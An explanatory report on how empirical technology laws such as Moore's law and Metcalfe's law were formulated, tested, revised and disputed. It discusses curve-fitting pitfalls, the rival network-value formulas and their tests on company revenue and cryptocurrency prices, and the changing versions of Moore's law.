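# How often empirical technology laws break, and what that means for trusting AI scaling laws

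## What a technology law is, and what counts as breaking one

A technology law is a regularity that people fit to past data on a technology and then use to predict its future. The best known is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Wright's law relates the cost of a product to the number of units already built, and Metcalfe's law relates the value of a network to the number of its users. Engineers, investors and governments use such laws to plan, and forecasts of artificial intelligence now rely on newer ones. None of them has the standing of a law of physics, because each came from extending a simple curve that lay close to past data.

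According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the philosopher held that a scientific law is universal, while a trend is a fact about one stretch of history and may reverse when the conditions behind it change. He named technical progress among the trends that people confuse with laws. He also argued that no society can predict its own future knowledge, which is a problem for anyone forecasting inventions.

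Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested whether innovation can be forecast, while granting that the idea might look like a contradiction in terms. They ran a hindcast, using the data available at past dates to forecast the costs of 53 technologies and comparing the forecasts with what followed. They found long-run cost trends consistent enough to forecast with, within error ranges they could calculate, and they did not need to know which inventions were behind any particular fall in cost. Popper's argument still holds against certainty, but he never denied that trends exist or that watching them has practical use, and the size of the errors can be measured.

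### Three forms of law

The first form is exponential change over time:

p = p₀·e^(μt)

Here p₀ is the starting value, t is time in years and μ is a constant rate, negative when a cost is falling. p changes by the same factor over any two periods of equal length, so a growing quantity has a fixed doubling time, ln 2 / μ, and a shrinking one has a fixed halving time. In Farmer and Lafond's example of solar modules, a watt of capacity cost $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) and $0.82 in 2013. The inflation-adjusted cost therefore fell by a factor of about 2,330 in 57 years, which gives a μ of roughly −0.136 and a halving time of about five years. Since 1980 the cost has fallen by an average of about 10% a year, a halving time of nearer six and a half years, so the decline must have been faster before 1980. The formula does not guarantee progress, because μ can be zero. The inflation-adjusted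 price of coal has stayed within a factor of about three over 150 years, with no trend that Farmer and Lafond could distinguish from zero.

The second form is a power law in cumulative effort:

cost = a·x^ω

In this formula, x is usually the total number of units produced to date, a is the cost of the first unit, and the exponent ω is negative when experience lowers cost. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^ω. If ω is −0.32, for instance, each doubling reduces the cost to about 80% of its previous level, so the learning rate (the percentage fall per doubling) is about 20%. The formula doesn't include time, so a factory that doubles its cumulative output in a year should see the same percentage fall in cost as one that takes a decade.

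Metcalfe's law has the third form, a static relation between size and value:

V ∝ n²

Under Metcalfe's law, doubling the number of users makes a network four times as valuable. This is also a power law, but its exponent came from an argument about how many pairs of users can connect, and it describes a network at one moment. Using it to forecast a network's value requires a separate forecast of the number of users.

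### Straight lines on logarithmic axes

Taking logarithms of the first two formulas gives

ln p = ln p₀ + μt

ln cost = ln a + ω·ln x

The exponential plots as a straight line with slope μ when only the vertical axis is logarithmic, and the power law plots as a straight line with slope ω when both axes are. Analysts use this difference as a first check on which form their data follow. *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007) describes the same check for statistical distributions, where an exponential is straight with one logarithmic axis but bends with two.

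Looking for a straight line on logarithmic axes is a weak test of a technology law. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) treats straightness on doubly logarithmic axes as necessary for a power law but far from sufficient. The paper is about histograms, but the same problem applies to technology data, since many curves look straight over a short range. Logarithmic axes also make errors look smaller. On a logarithmic chart covering the whole fall in solar prices, a forecast that is wrong by a factor of two misses by less than a tenth of the chart's height.

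One set of data can even give a straight line on both kinds of plot. Suppose cumulative production grows as x = A·e^(gt) while cost falls as B·e^(−mt). Solving the first equation for t and substituting it into the second gives

cost = B·(x/A)^(−m/g)

which is a power law with exponent −m/g. The technology scholar Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, checked it on 62 technologies and found that the fitted exponents clustered tightly around the predicted ratio. So long as production grows at a steady rate, then, no plot of past points will reveal whether cost depends on time or on production.

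### Why a good fit is weak evidence

Shmueli (2011) observes in *To Explain or to Predict?* that researchers in many disciplines assume a model that explains the data well will also predict well. For trends over time, this assumption can fail in at least three ways.

A series can appear to have a trend when it has none. Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, studied trendless random walks, series in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. A straight line fitted to such a series still gives an R² of around 0.44, meaning that time appears to account for 44% of the variation, and using a longer series does not fix the problem. The standard tests for a trend are also strongly biased towards finding one. This happens because each random step has a permanent effect, so a run of chance steps moves the series to a new level,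 and a line fitted afterwards slopes towards it. Farmer and Lafond also model technology costs as random walks, but with a steady drift added, and their model forecast better than the usual line through scattered points.

A formula can also be too flexible. Nagy and colleagues tested a model from the economist William Nordhaus in which cost depends on both time and cumulative production. It fitted past data well but made such large, inconsistent errors on data not used to fit it that they dropped it from their comparison. Because production usually grows exponentially, time and the logarithm of cumulative production rise almost together, so different weightings of the two can fit past data about equally well.

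The third trouble is that a coming bend may leave no mark on the early points. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, examine S-shaped curves, which accelerate, pass an inflection point and level off at a ceiling L. The standard one, the logistic curve, obeys

dy/dt = k·(1 − y/L)·y

While y is far below L, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential. Early data therefore determine the growth rate k but barely constrain the ceiling L. Sandberg and colleagues then replace the bracket with a term that stays at exactly 1 until y reaches half the ceiling. Curves with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 are now identical at first, so even infinitely many noise-free measurements from that period could not distinguish them.

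Forecasters who expect a trend to stall also have trouble predicting when it will. Those who fit S-curves tend to place the inflection point close to the date of the forecast, whenever they make it. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Production kept rising, and so did the number of papers predicting an imminent peak. Because oil is finite, these forecasters were right to expect a peak eventually, but they could not determine its date from their data.

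### Five outcomes

What happens to a law after its publication is seldom a plain pass or fail. Five outcomes recur in the histories that follow.

| Outcome | What happens | Effect on a forecast made earlier |
|---|---|---|
| The law holds | New points fall on the extended line, within the usual scatter | Roughly right |
| Its slope is revised | The form survives with a different rate | Wrong by a factor that grows each year |
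| The quantity is changed | People carry the name over to another measure | Untested, unless someone still tracks the old measure |
| Its form is disputed | Analysts fit different curves to much the same points | Depends on the curve; the gap may open late |
| The trend ends or jumps | Progress stops, or shifts abruptly to a new level or pace | Wrong, often quickly |

Moore's law has changed in both its rate and the quantity it describes. In 1965, Gordon Moore projected that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year. Ten years later he revised this to every two years, which reduces the growth over a decade from a factor of 1,024 to a factor of 32. People also applied the name to computing speed, with a doubling time of 18 months.

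*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* disputes the form of six trends that earlier researchers had taken to be exponential. When fitted with a model that lets the rate of progress vary, all six had doubling times that shrank over time. The technologies had not changed between the two analyses, but anyone extending the original exponential trends would have forecast too little progress, which can harm a plan as much as forecasting too much.

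In this report, a trend break is a lasting change in the slope or form of a fitted trend, whether the trend slows, speeds up or jumps. A revised slope is not always a trend break, because some revisions only correct an estimate based on too few data points.

The number of laws that have broken depends on which rows of the table one counts. On a strict reading, Moore's law failed within about a decade, when Moore changed the rate, but on a lenient reading it held for nearly half a century. The number also depends on the data. Nagy and colleagues included a technology in their database only if it kept the same functional unit throughout the period, which is sensible for measuring errors but excludes many of the cases in which the quantity changed. A count also ignores the size of the breaks. Farmer and Lafond see several clear structural breaks in their cost data, and their forecast errors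 include the effect of those breaks, but they judge them neither large enough nor common enough to defeat forecasting. A law can therefore remain useful after it breaks. People may also keep using a law's name after they have stopped measuring what it first described.

### Conditional and unconditional laws

Conditional technology laws, such as Wright's law and Metcalfe's law, predict how much an output will change if an input grows by a given amount. Unconditional laws, such as Moore's law, predict what level will be reached by a given date. Popper made the same distinction and called unconditional predictions prophecies. He argued that astronomers can give an unconditional date for an eclipse only because they combine conditional laws with the knowledge that the solar system is isolated, stationary and repetitive; an industry has none of these properties.

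A conditional law moves part of the difficulty to its input. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested Wright's law on past data using the production figures that actually followed, as is common in such tests. A real forecaster does not have those figures. It is also not always clear what to count as the input. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) modelled the cost of electrolysers, which split water to make hydrogen, and compared cases in which all variants and regions learn from one another with cases in which each learns separately. Plausible choices gave widely different cost paths.

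Either kind of law can fail while the other holds. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) includes data on the M-20 armoured car, which Ford began building in May 1943. Output climbed to 400 a month by September, dropped steeply by the following spring and never regained its peak. Projecting the summer's growth by date would have given far more vehicles by 1944, and therefore a faster fall in cost. The conditional relation held. Labour hours per vehicle kept falling, and plotted against cumulative production on logarithmic axes they stayed close to a straight line. The conditional relation does not always hold so well. An earlier study of Boeing's B-17 bomber plant found that productivity stopped growing when production was cut back. Across their whole wartime dataset, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer attribute only about half of the fall in costs to experience,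 and the rest to the passage of time.

Computer chips show the reverse, a trend over time that held while the relation between research effort and progress broke. Many models of economic growth assume that a constant number of researchers produces a constant rate of improvement. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption against Moore's law. Chip density had grown by about 35% a year for nearly half a century, but each doubling had come to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2016) found a milder version of this pattern in 28 fields of technology. Performance closely followed an exponential in time in all of them, but in nine it fitted poorly to a power law in the number of patents, the paper's measure of effort. The steady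 growth in chip density depended on the industry continually enlarging its research effort, and the trend alone could not be used to tell how long the industry could keep doing so.

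## Network value: Metcalfe's law and its rivals

Metcalfe's law began as a sales argument, with no data behind it. Robert Metcalfe invented Ethernet, a technology for connecting computers within a building, and sold it through his company, 3Com. Metcalfe (2006), in *Metcalfe's Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networks*, describes a 35mm slide that he showed early customers in about 1980 to persuade them to try larger networks. The slide compared cost with value. Cost rises in a straight line, C·N for N users at a cost of C each, while value rises as A·N², where A is the value of one connection. The two are equal when

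C·N = A·N², or N = C/A

A network is worth more than it costs once it passes a certain size, which Metcalfe called critical mass. 3Com's first Ethernet card sold for $5,000 in 1980. If each connection had been worth $100 (an invented figure), a network would have needed 50 users to pay for itself, and a customer who tried it with five users would have been disappointed. By 1982 the card cost $1,000, and ten users would have been enough.

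The writer George Gilder named the slide "Metcalfe's law" in 1993, and investors took it up during the internet boom. Yoo (2015), in *Moore's Law, Metcalfe's Law, and the Theory of Optimal Interoperability*, quotes the chairman of the US communications regulator, who in 1996 called Metcalfe's law and Moore's law "the best foundation for understanding the Internet". If a network's value grows faster than its cost, a company can reasonably pursue users first and profits later. The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum blamed the law for that habit when it announced *Metcalfe's Law Is Wrong* (2006), the best-known criticism of the law.

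### Counting links

In a network of n users, each can contact n − 1 others, so there are n(n − 1) possible links, or half as many if a link from Ann to Bob is the same as one from Bob to Ann. Counted that way, two users form one pair, four form six and eight form 28. When n is large the −1 hardly matters, so the number of possible links grows as n², which nobody disputes.

Metcalfe had to assume that every possible link is worth the same in order to turn a count of links into an estimate of value. Yoo collects evidence that people use very few of their links. The average American telephoned only five people more than once in a month, and the average Facebook user exchanged personal messages with about six. An unused link may still be worth something, because people like knowing they could reach a stranger, but it is unlikely to be worth as much as a link to a spouse or an employer. Metcalfe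 conceded in 1995 that someone able to reach 50 million people might not have much to say to each of them.

Value may even fall as a network grows. Brad Templeton (2006), in *On the refutation of Metcalfe's law*, gives the example of mailing lists, where new members bring spam and so many serious messages that nobody has time to read them all. Metcalfe also allowed for this, suggesting that A might shrink once a network passes some size. But if A can vary with N in any way, A·N² can match any set of values, and the law no longer predicts anything.

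### Groups, links and Zipf's law

Sarnoff's law, named after the broadcaster David Sarnoff, is a more modest rival to Metcalfe's law. It makes value proportional to n, which suits an audience whose members never talk to one another.

David Reed based a network's value on the number of groups its users can form. Each of n users can be in or out of a group, which gives 2ⁿ combinations, or 2ⁿ − n − 1 without the empty group and the groups of one. Ten users can form 1,013 groups. Under Reed's law, each new user roughly doubles the value of the whole network, whether it has ten members or ten million, which cannot remain true of a real network for long.

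Odlyzko and Tilly (2005), in *A refutation of Metcalfe's Law*, proposed n·log(n), and Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly (2006), in *Metcalfe's Law Is Wrong*, brought the proposal to a wide audience. They relied on Zipf's law, a rule of thumb for ranked lists: the second item is about half as large as the first, the third about a third as large, and so on. Suppose a user ranks everyone else on the network by how much the connection is worth. If the best contact is worth 1, the whole list is worth

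1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1) ≈ ln n + 0.58

Multiplying the value to each user by the number of users, n, gives a total that grows roughly as n·log(n). On a network of one million, a user's whole list of contacts is worth about 14.4 times the best contact. On a network of ten million, it is worth 16.7 times the best contact, so adding nine million people makes the network only 16% more valuable to each existing user.

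| Law | What it counts | Formula | Growth in value from 1 million to 10 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarnoff | Users | n | 10 times |
| Odlyzko and Tilly | Links, weighted by Zipf's law | n·log(n) | 11.7 times |
| Metcalfe | Links, all equal | n² | 100 times |
| Reed | Groups | 2ⁿ | A number about 2.7 million digits long |

The estimate of total value depends on Zipf's law, which is itself an assumption. Suppose a user's k-th best contact is worth 1/kˢ, so that value falls faster with rank when s is larger. For s between 0 and 1, the network's total value grows approximately as n^(2−s). Metcalfe's law is the case s = 0, and Zipf's law is the case s = 1, which gives n·log(n). If s is greater than 1, the combined value of one user's contacts approaches a fixed limit as the network grows, so total value grows only in proportion to n. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how fast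 a contact's value falls with rank, which may well differ between a telephone network and a dating site.

### Do networks behave as if the law were true?

Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly also argued from the behaviour of companies. Suppose a network with m users connects to one with n users. Under Metcalfe's law, each of the m users gains n new links and each of the n users gains m, so each side gains m·n. Because the gains are equal even if one network is ten times the size of the other, the companies that run them should want to connect regardless of size.

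Under n·log(n), the smaller network gains more when two networks join. Suppose a network of ten million joins one of one million, and count the value of a member's best contact as one unit. The members of the larger network gain 10 million × ln(1.1), or about 0.95 million units in total, and the members of the smaller gain 1 million × ln(11), or about 2.4 million. Because the smaller network gains about two and a half times as much, the larger might well demand payment or refuse to join. Large networks have often refused, which the three took as evidence against n².

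The economist Leo Van Hove replied in 2014 that this argument is flawed. The weak step is inferring an owner's profit from the value that users receive. Yoo notes that once networks interconnect, a customer can reach everyone through any of them and has less reason to choose one over another. The owner of the larger network may then lose its main advantage over its competitor, even if every user is better off. One would therefore expect such an owner to refuse to connect whether value grows as n² or as n·log(n).

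Templeton, who refereed the 2006 article, pointed out that separate e-mail networks had all merged into one, while instant-messaging networks had mostly stayed separate. Both kinds connect people in pairs, so a difference in the value of links is unlikely to explain why only the e-mail networks merged.

### Tests on company revenue

In 2006 Metcalfe wrote that nobody, including himself, had ever evaluated his law numerically, and he challenged his critics to try their formula on real networks. In 2013 he tested his own on Facebook data from 2004 to 2013, using monthly active users for n and annual revenue for value, and found a good fit. *Tencent and Facebook Data Validate Metcalfe's Law* (Zhang, Liu and Xu, 2015) added data from Tencent, the Chinese company that runs the messaging services QQ and WeChat, compared the four laws in the table above, and found that n² fitted best.

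*Empirical validation of Metcalfe's law* (Madureira, den Hartog and colleagues, 2013) used patterns of internet use instead of one company's accounts. *Testing Metcalfe's law* (Van Hove, 2016) re-examined their data and found that n² fitted better than n·log(n), but it also found flaws in the existing tests generally. A proper test has to specify the network effect and market it concerns, adjust the size of a network that serves several markets, and allow for changes in quality over time. It also has to separate figures for individuals from figures for the whole network. If total value grows as n², the value to each user grows only as n, so a square law is the wrong formula to test on data about individuals.

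Metcalfe's law stopped being the best fit once the data covered more years. Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Facebook and Tencent Data Fit a Cube Law Better than Metcalfe's Law*, extended the series to 2020 for Facebook and 2019 for Tencent. For Facebook, the typical error was 2.6% of the data's range with n³ and 5.7% with n². For Tencent, n⁴ fit slightly better than n³. They also refitted each formula to series that ended in earlier years. For Facebook, Metcalfe's law fit best in every series ending by 2013, and the cube law fit best in every series ending later. For Tencent, the switch came in 2017.

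The table below uses their coefficients for a simple hindcast. Each formula was fitted to data up to 2013, and n² clearly fit both companies best. The table applies these fitted formulas to the number of users each company later had (2.80 billion for Facebook in 2020 and 1.89 billion for Tencent in 2019).

| Formula fitted up to 2013 | Facebook revenue, 2020 | Tencent revenue, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
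| n | $14 billion | $12 billion |
| n·log(n) | $22 billion | $13 billion |
| n² | $39 billion | $26 billion |
| n³ | $98 billion | $47 billion |
| n⁴ | $232 billion | $79 billion |
| Actual | $86 billion | $54 billion |

The formula that fit best in 2013 predicted less than half of the later revenue in both cases, even though the hindcast used the actual number of users. For Facebook, having to forecast users too would have increased the error. In 2015 Zhang and colleagues fitted an S-curve to Facebook's user numbers and got a ceiling of 1.45 billion. Under the n² formula, a network of that size would bring in about $11 billion a year, an eighth of what Facebook earned in 2020. The 2023 fit put the ceiling at 3.03 billion, another case in which early data were little help in estimating where an S-curve would level off.

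The cube law did much better in this hindcast, but that does not show it is a law of networks. Between 2013 and 2020, Facebook's users increased 2.3 times and its revenue 10.9 times, close to the 11.8 times that a cube law predicts. But n² would fit equally well if the revenue from each link had also risen by 11% a year for reasons unrelated to size, such as better advertising tools. Even n·log(n) would fit, with a rise of 24% a year. A single company's history cannot separate the effects of users and time because the two went up together, just as cumulative production and time do in the data on manufacturing costs. They are even harder to separate over a short range of sizes, since n² and n³ differ by a factor of only 2.3 when users grow 2.3 times. If Facebook had grown a thousandfold over those seven years, the two laws would have differed by a factor of a thousand, and no plausible change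 in advertising could have hidden the difference.

Revenue is also a doubtful proxy for a network's value. Almost 98% of Facebook's revenue in 2020 came from advertisers, while the users, who are supposed to benefit from the links, paid almost nothing. A network that does not yet sell advertising may have no revenue but be very valuable to its users. Tencent's revenue also includes money from financial services and other businesses. When Zhang and Xu removed the revenue unrelated to its social networks, the switch from n² to n³ moved from 2017 to 2018, and n⁴ no longer came out best. No formula in which value rises with n can fit Tencent's results for 2019, when revenue rose by 19% while the number of users fell slightly, from 1.91 to 1.89 billion.

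How a company charges can affect which law its revenue seems to follow. *Networks Revenues and Enterprise Value Metcalfe's Law Revisited* finds that n² best fits Facebook's revenue, while a straight line fits that of the film-streaming company Netflix. Netflix subscribers pay a fee and do not connect with one another, so revenue is close to price times n by simple accounting. Zhang and Xu found other patterns at smaller networks such as LinkedIn, where n·log(n) fitted best in the early periods and n² in the later ones.

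Zhang and Xu found that costs at Facebook and Tencent also grew roughly as n³, rather than linearly, as Metcalfe's slide had assumed. But they define cost as revenue minus profit, so cost and revenue would tend to rise together regardless of how the network changed.

The essayist Gwern concludes from such company data, in *Metcalfe's Law*, that networks do gain value much as Metcalfe guessed, with hints of diseconomies at large sizes. But the data show only that revenue grew faster than the number of users at several large social networks. This counts against Sarnoff's law as a description of their revenue, but doesn't establish how much of the extra growth came from size.

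### Tests on cryptocurrency prices

Cryptocurrencies seemed to offer a cleaner test, because the market prices the entire network every day. In *Are Bitcoin Bubbles Predictable?*, Wheatley, Sornette and colleagues (2018) compared Bitcoin's total market value with its number of active addresses, the account numbers that send and receive coins, using 2,782 daily values from July 2010 to February 2018. They estimated that market value grew as the number of active addresses raised to the power 1.69, rather than assuming Metcalfe's exponent of 2, and the fit had an R² of 0.95. They interpreted this to mean that a typical user in a network of a million deals with about 10,000 others.

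The exponent looks precise, with a standard error of 0.0076, but Wheatley and colleagues warn against trusting that figure. The errors are not independent, since Bitcoin's value stays far above the fitted line for months during a bubble and far below it after a crash. Two unrelated series that both trend upwards will often give a high R², the same problem that Nelson and Kang found with random walks. A rising price also attracts users, so causation runs both ways. Active addresses are a poor count of people, because one person can have many and Bitcoin's developer guide recommends using a new one for each payment. When Wheatley and colleagues fitted only the data from 2016 onwards, the exponent rose above 2.5.

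They used the formula mainly to judge whether Bitcoin was overpriced. In early 2018 it implied a market value of about $44 billion, against an actual $170 billion, and the price did fall steeply that year. They called their long-term projections of user numbers "effectively meaningless". A curve fitted from 2012 levelled off at 28 million users, while one fitted from 2010 levelled off at 939 billion, more than a hundred times the world's population.

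Later tests could use data from the crash of 2018 and the recovery of 2019. *Cryptoasset Competition and Market Concentration in the Presence of Network Effects* (Stylianou, Herlihy and colleagues, 2021) studied six cryptocurrencies from their beginnings to early 2020. It measured value by price and by the amount of money transferred, and users by the number of addresses that held a balance and the number active in the past six months. The results depended heavily on which measures were used. For Ethereum, the correlation between value and users was 0.48 with price and active addresses but only 0.05 with transfers and addresses holding a balance. For Tezos, a younger currency, all four correlations were negative.

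Stylianou and colleagues also counted the days on which users increased and the price rose by a larger percentage. Such days made up between 29% and 45% of the total, depending on the currency. The researchers concluded that network effects are real but too inconsistent to use for valuation. The daily count is weak evidence for either claim. If user numbers rise slowly while the price moves at random, the price will rise by a larger percentage on nearly half of all days, even without a network effect. And a relation between users and price that holds over a decade could still not show up in daily changes.

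Their review of earlier work is more damaging to the law. Most studies that supported Metcalfe's law for Bitcoin used data ending near the price peak of January 2018. Timothy Peterson, who wrote one of the best-known studies, later extended his data to 2019 and confirmed the law again, but only after leaving out long periods in which the price was far from the model's prediction. He left them out on the grounds that traders had manipulated the price. That may be true, but the formula would still have misled an investor who relied on it during those periods.

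### An output nobody defined

Value can be defined precisely. A reader of Templeton's 2006 post recalled a definition that an MIT professor named Staelin had used in the business case for a satellite telephone service. If S of M potential customers subscribe, and each wants to call people at random, the chance that the other party is also a subscriber is S/M. Multiplying by the number of subscribers gives S²/M, which is Metcalfe's law with value defined, and one could test it against call records. The reader added that people had seen the flaw at once. Callers belong to groups whose members tend to subscribe together, so calls are far from random.

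Wang, Wang and Jiang (2023), in *Emergence of Metcalfe's Law*, define a network's value as its traffic. They observe that tests on data have supported each of the conflicting laws, and try to explain this with a model of how messages spread. Traffic in the model depends on how many contacts users have, how many of those contacts receive each message, and how far away they are. Depending on the settings, traffic grows as n, n·log(n) or n², but never as n³ if users send data at a constant rate. The model makes it plausible that different networks follow different laws, and it could help engineers decide how much capacity to build. But more traffic doesn't always mean more value, since a flood of spam would raise traffic while making the network worse for its users.

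The older formulas are all still in use. *Exchange Rate Determination for Cryptocurrency Mergers* (2026) lists n, n·log(n), n² and a fitted power of n as possible formulas for the part of a cryptocurrency's value that comes from its users. Of the five possible outcomes for a technology law, this is the disputed form, and more data of the same kind are unlikely to end the dispute. Critics can dismiss a good fit between revenue and n² because revenue is not value, and defenders can dismiss a poor fit for the same reason. Metcalfe's law has been neither confirmed nor cleanly refuted because nobody settled what quantity it predicts before testing it. The same problem arises when researchers use benchmark scores as a proxy for an AI model's ability.

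## Transistor density: Moore's law and its revisions

Moore's law began as a prediction about something easy to count, the number of electronic components on an integrated circuit. An integrated circuit holds several components and the wiring between them on one piece of silicon. In 1965 the trade magazine *Electronics* asked Gordon Moore, who ran the research laboratory at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of these circuits, to predict the industry's next ten years. Integrated circuits then cost more than the same circuits wired together from separate parts, and Moore wanted to persuade customers that they would become the cheaper option.

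### The cheapest chip

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, reasoned from the cost of a single component. A simple chip costs about the same to make and package whether it holds five components or ten, so adding components spreads that cost more thinly. But each addition also makes it likelier that a defect will ruin the chip. In symbols,

cost per component = C / (n·Y(n))

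where C is the cost of making one chip, n is the number of components on it, and Y(n) is the yield, the fraction of chips that work. Because yield falls as n rises, the cost per component follows a U-shaped curve. Moore gave no formula for yield, but a simple one shows the effect. If Y = e^(−n/m), the cost is lowest when n = m. With m at 50, a chip of 25 components costs 21% more per component than the cheapest chip, and a chip of 100 costs 36% more. Better manufacturing raises m, which moves the bottom of the curve towards larger and cheaper circuits.

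On Moore's curves, cost per component was lowest at about 10 components per chip in 1962 and 50 in 1965. He expected that number to reach about 1,000 in 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component. He then plotted the number of components in Fairchild's circuits by year. Laws (2015) points out in *Moore's Law@50* that he drew his line through just five data points. The first was a single transistor from 1959, and the last was a chip of about 60 components that Fairchild had not yet released. Along the line, the number of components doubled every year. Sixteen doublings from one component in 1959 give 65,536, so Moore predicted that the chip with the lowest cost per component in 1975 would hold 65,000.

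Other experts were no better able to judge such a forecast. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) recalls a 1964 panel of semiconductor executives. One predicted that within about a decade the industry would make 750 million logic gates (small circuits that perform one logical step) a year. Another predicted 250,000 gates on each wafer, the silicon disc that chips are cut from, and a third predicted a cost of $10 a wafer. Together these forecasts implied that the whole industry would spend $30,000 a year on manufacturing. Moore thought the forecast of 750 million gates a year was perceptive and the forecast of 250,000 gates a wafer was ridiculous, but the industry did reach 250,000 gates a wafer, and 750 million gates a year proved far too low.

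By 1975 Intel, which Moore had co-founded, had a memory chip with about 32,000 components, half the number he had predicted. This is a small miss after growth of several hundredfold, equivalent to doubling about every 13 months instead of every 12. But Moore's forecast was for the chip with the lowest cost per component, and Tuomi (2002) argues in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that this one probably did not qualify, since Intel soon withdrew it.

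### Where the growth came from

Moore (1975), in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, divided the growth in components per chip since 1959 into three factors. The largest chips had about 20 times the area, and finer lines allowed about 32 times as many components in a given area. Together these account for a 640-fold increase, but sixteen years of annual doubling amounts to about 65,000-fold. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that removed the wasted space between components.

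Because the factors multiply, the way to compare them is to take logarithms and count how many doublings each one supplied.

| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doublings | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 | 27% |
| Finer lines | 32 | 5.0 | 31% |
| Cleverness | 100 | 6.6 | 42% |
| All three | 64,000 | 16.0 | 100% |

Larger chips and finer lines therefore supplied 58% of the growth. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (2015) gives their share as about half. Moore explains in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995) that the figure was "more like 60 percent", but he rounded it to half because he did not trust the data that far.

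Tuomi objects that the factor of 100 is based on a chip with some 64,000 components, when the actual chip had 32,000. The criticism is fair but changes little. With 32,000 components, the cleverness factor falls to 50 and its share to 38%, still the largest of the three.

Moore's breakdown of the growth into its sources mattered because one source, design cleverness, was running out. Intel's new memory chip was a charge-coupled device (CCD), which holds data as packets of electric charge in a tightly packed grid. It had almost no wasted space left to remove, and Moore thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four. After that, growth would have to come from larger chips and finer lines. If these had supplied half of the doublings so far, relying on them alone would lengthen the doubling time from one year to two.

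Without the rounding, finer lines and larger chips had supplied 9.3 doublings in sixteen years, or one every 21 months. Moore compared both rates with the chips of the following two decades and found that the unrounded one matched them closely. Line widths had stayed almost exactly on their earlier trend, while chip area had grown slightly more slowly. Moore could foresee the change of slope, which a straight line through the total could not have shown, because he had separated out the factor that was near its limit.

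The same paper contains a trend that failed badly. Moore observed that wafers had grown about as fast as chips and expected that growth to continue. A colleague at Intel later told him that this implied wafers 57 inches across by 2000. In 2005, the industry's largest wafers were 300 mm across, or about 12 inches.

### A break that came early

Moore forecast a gradual slowdown, from doubling every year to doubling every two years by the end of the decade. He assumed the yearly doubling would continue for a while because he knew that Intel had larger CCD memories in development.

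The larger memories never reached the market. Packaging materials gave off alpha particles, a form of radiation, and a single particle could erase several stored bits. Other types of memory had the same problem, but CCDs were especially sensitive to it, and Intel abandoned them as memory. The slope changed immediately. Moore wrote of the episode in 2006 that he "knew too much."

Doubling every year multiplies the number of components by 32 in five years, while doubling every two years multiplies it by 5.7. A forecast that used the old yearly rate from 1975 to 1980 would have ended up nearly six times too high. Switching to the two-year rate in 1980 without also correcting the component count would have kept later forecasts too high by the same factor.

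### What the law came to count

Moore's 1965 forecast was about the chip with the lowest cost per component, but by 1975 he was plotting the most complex chips on sale. He later argued that the two should be similar in size because cost per component rises steeply beyond the minimum. But by 1979 he was calling the curve a limit, and Tuomi notes that most of the Intel chips Moore plotted that year were 10 to 1,000 times below it.

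Engineers also switched from counting all components to counting only transistors, which had come to dominate newer circuits. The doubling time then depended on the type of chip. IEEE Spectrum gives about two years for logic chips such as microprocessors and about 18 months for memory, which is easier to design because it repeats one cell many times. Over 20 years, the first rate multiplies the count by about 1,000 and the second by about 10,000.

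The best-known version of the law, a doubling every 18 months, did not come from Moore. "I never said 18 months. I said one year, and then two years," he told an interviewer in 2000. He traced the figure to a colleague who had combined the two-year rule with rising clock speeds, the rate at which a processor steps through its work. Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law* identifies the colleague as the Intel executive David House. If performance is proportional to the number of transistors times clock speed, the rates add:

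1/18 = 1/24 + 1/72

An 18-month doubling of performance therefore requires clock speed to double every 72 months. The assumption behind this calculation is crude. Tuomi points out that Intel's 8088 processor needed about 12 clock cycles per instruction, while later processors could complete three or more instructions per cycle.

People then applied the 18-month doubling time to other quantities, including the number of transistors. By 2002 Intel's website wrongly credited the figure to Moore's 1965 paper.

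| When the version appeared | Quantity | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Components on the chip where each component is cheapest | 1 year |
| 1975 | Components on the most complex chip | 2 years, from about 1980 |
| 1980s | Transistors on a chip | 18 months |
| Early 1990s | Processing power of a chip | 18 months |
| 1990s | Computing power at a fixed price | 18 months |

The later versions of Moore's law could have been true even though Moore never proposed them, but evidence for one version is not evidence for another. For example, data on transistor counts cannot confirm a claim about prices.

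### Did any version fit?

Tuomi argues that Moore's law never accurately described the industry. He plotted the transistor counts of Intel's microprocessors and found that the doubling time kept changing. It was about 22 months in the first decade, closer to 33 months after the 80386 processor of the 1980s, and about 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families.

His figures contradict some versions of Moore's law more than others. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. Doubling every 18 months would have produced about 1.5 billion, about 35 times the actual number. Doubling every two years would have produced 52 million, 24% too many. For Intel's processors, the two-year version was therefore close over three decades, but it was unreliable within any one of them.

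Even that agreement is partly due to a change in what processors contained. In 1998 Intel sold a Celeron processor with 7.5 million transistors, and a few months later it released a version with 19 million. The extra transistors were memory that had previously sat on separate chips. Adding them raised the transistor count but did not make the processor's own logic any more complex.

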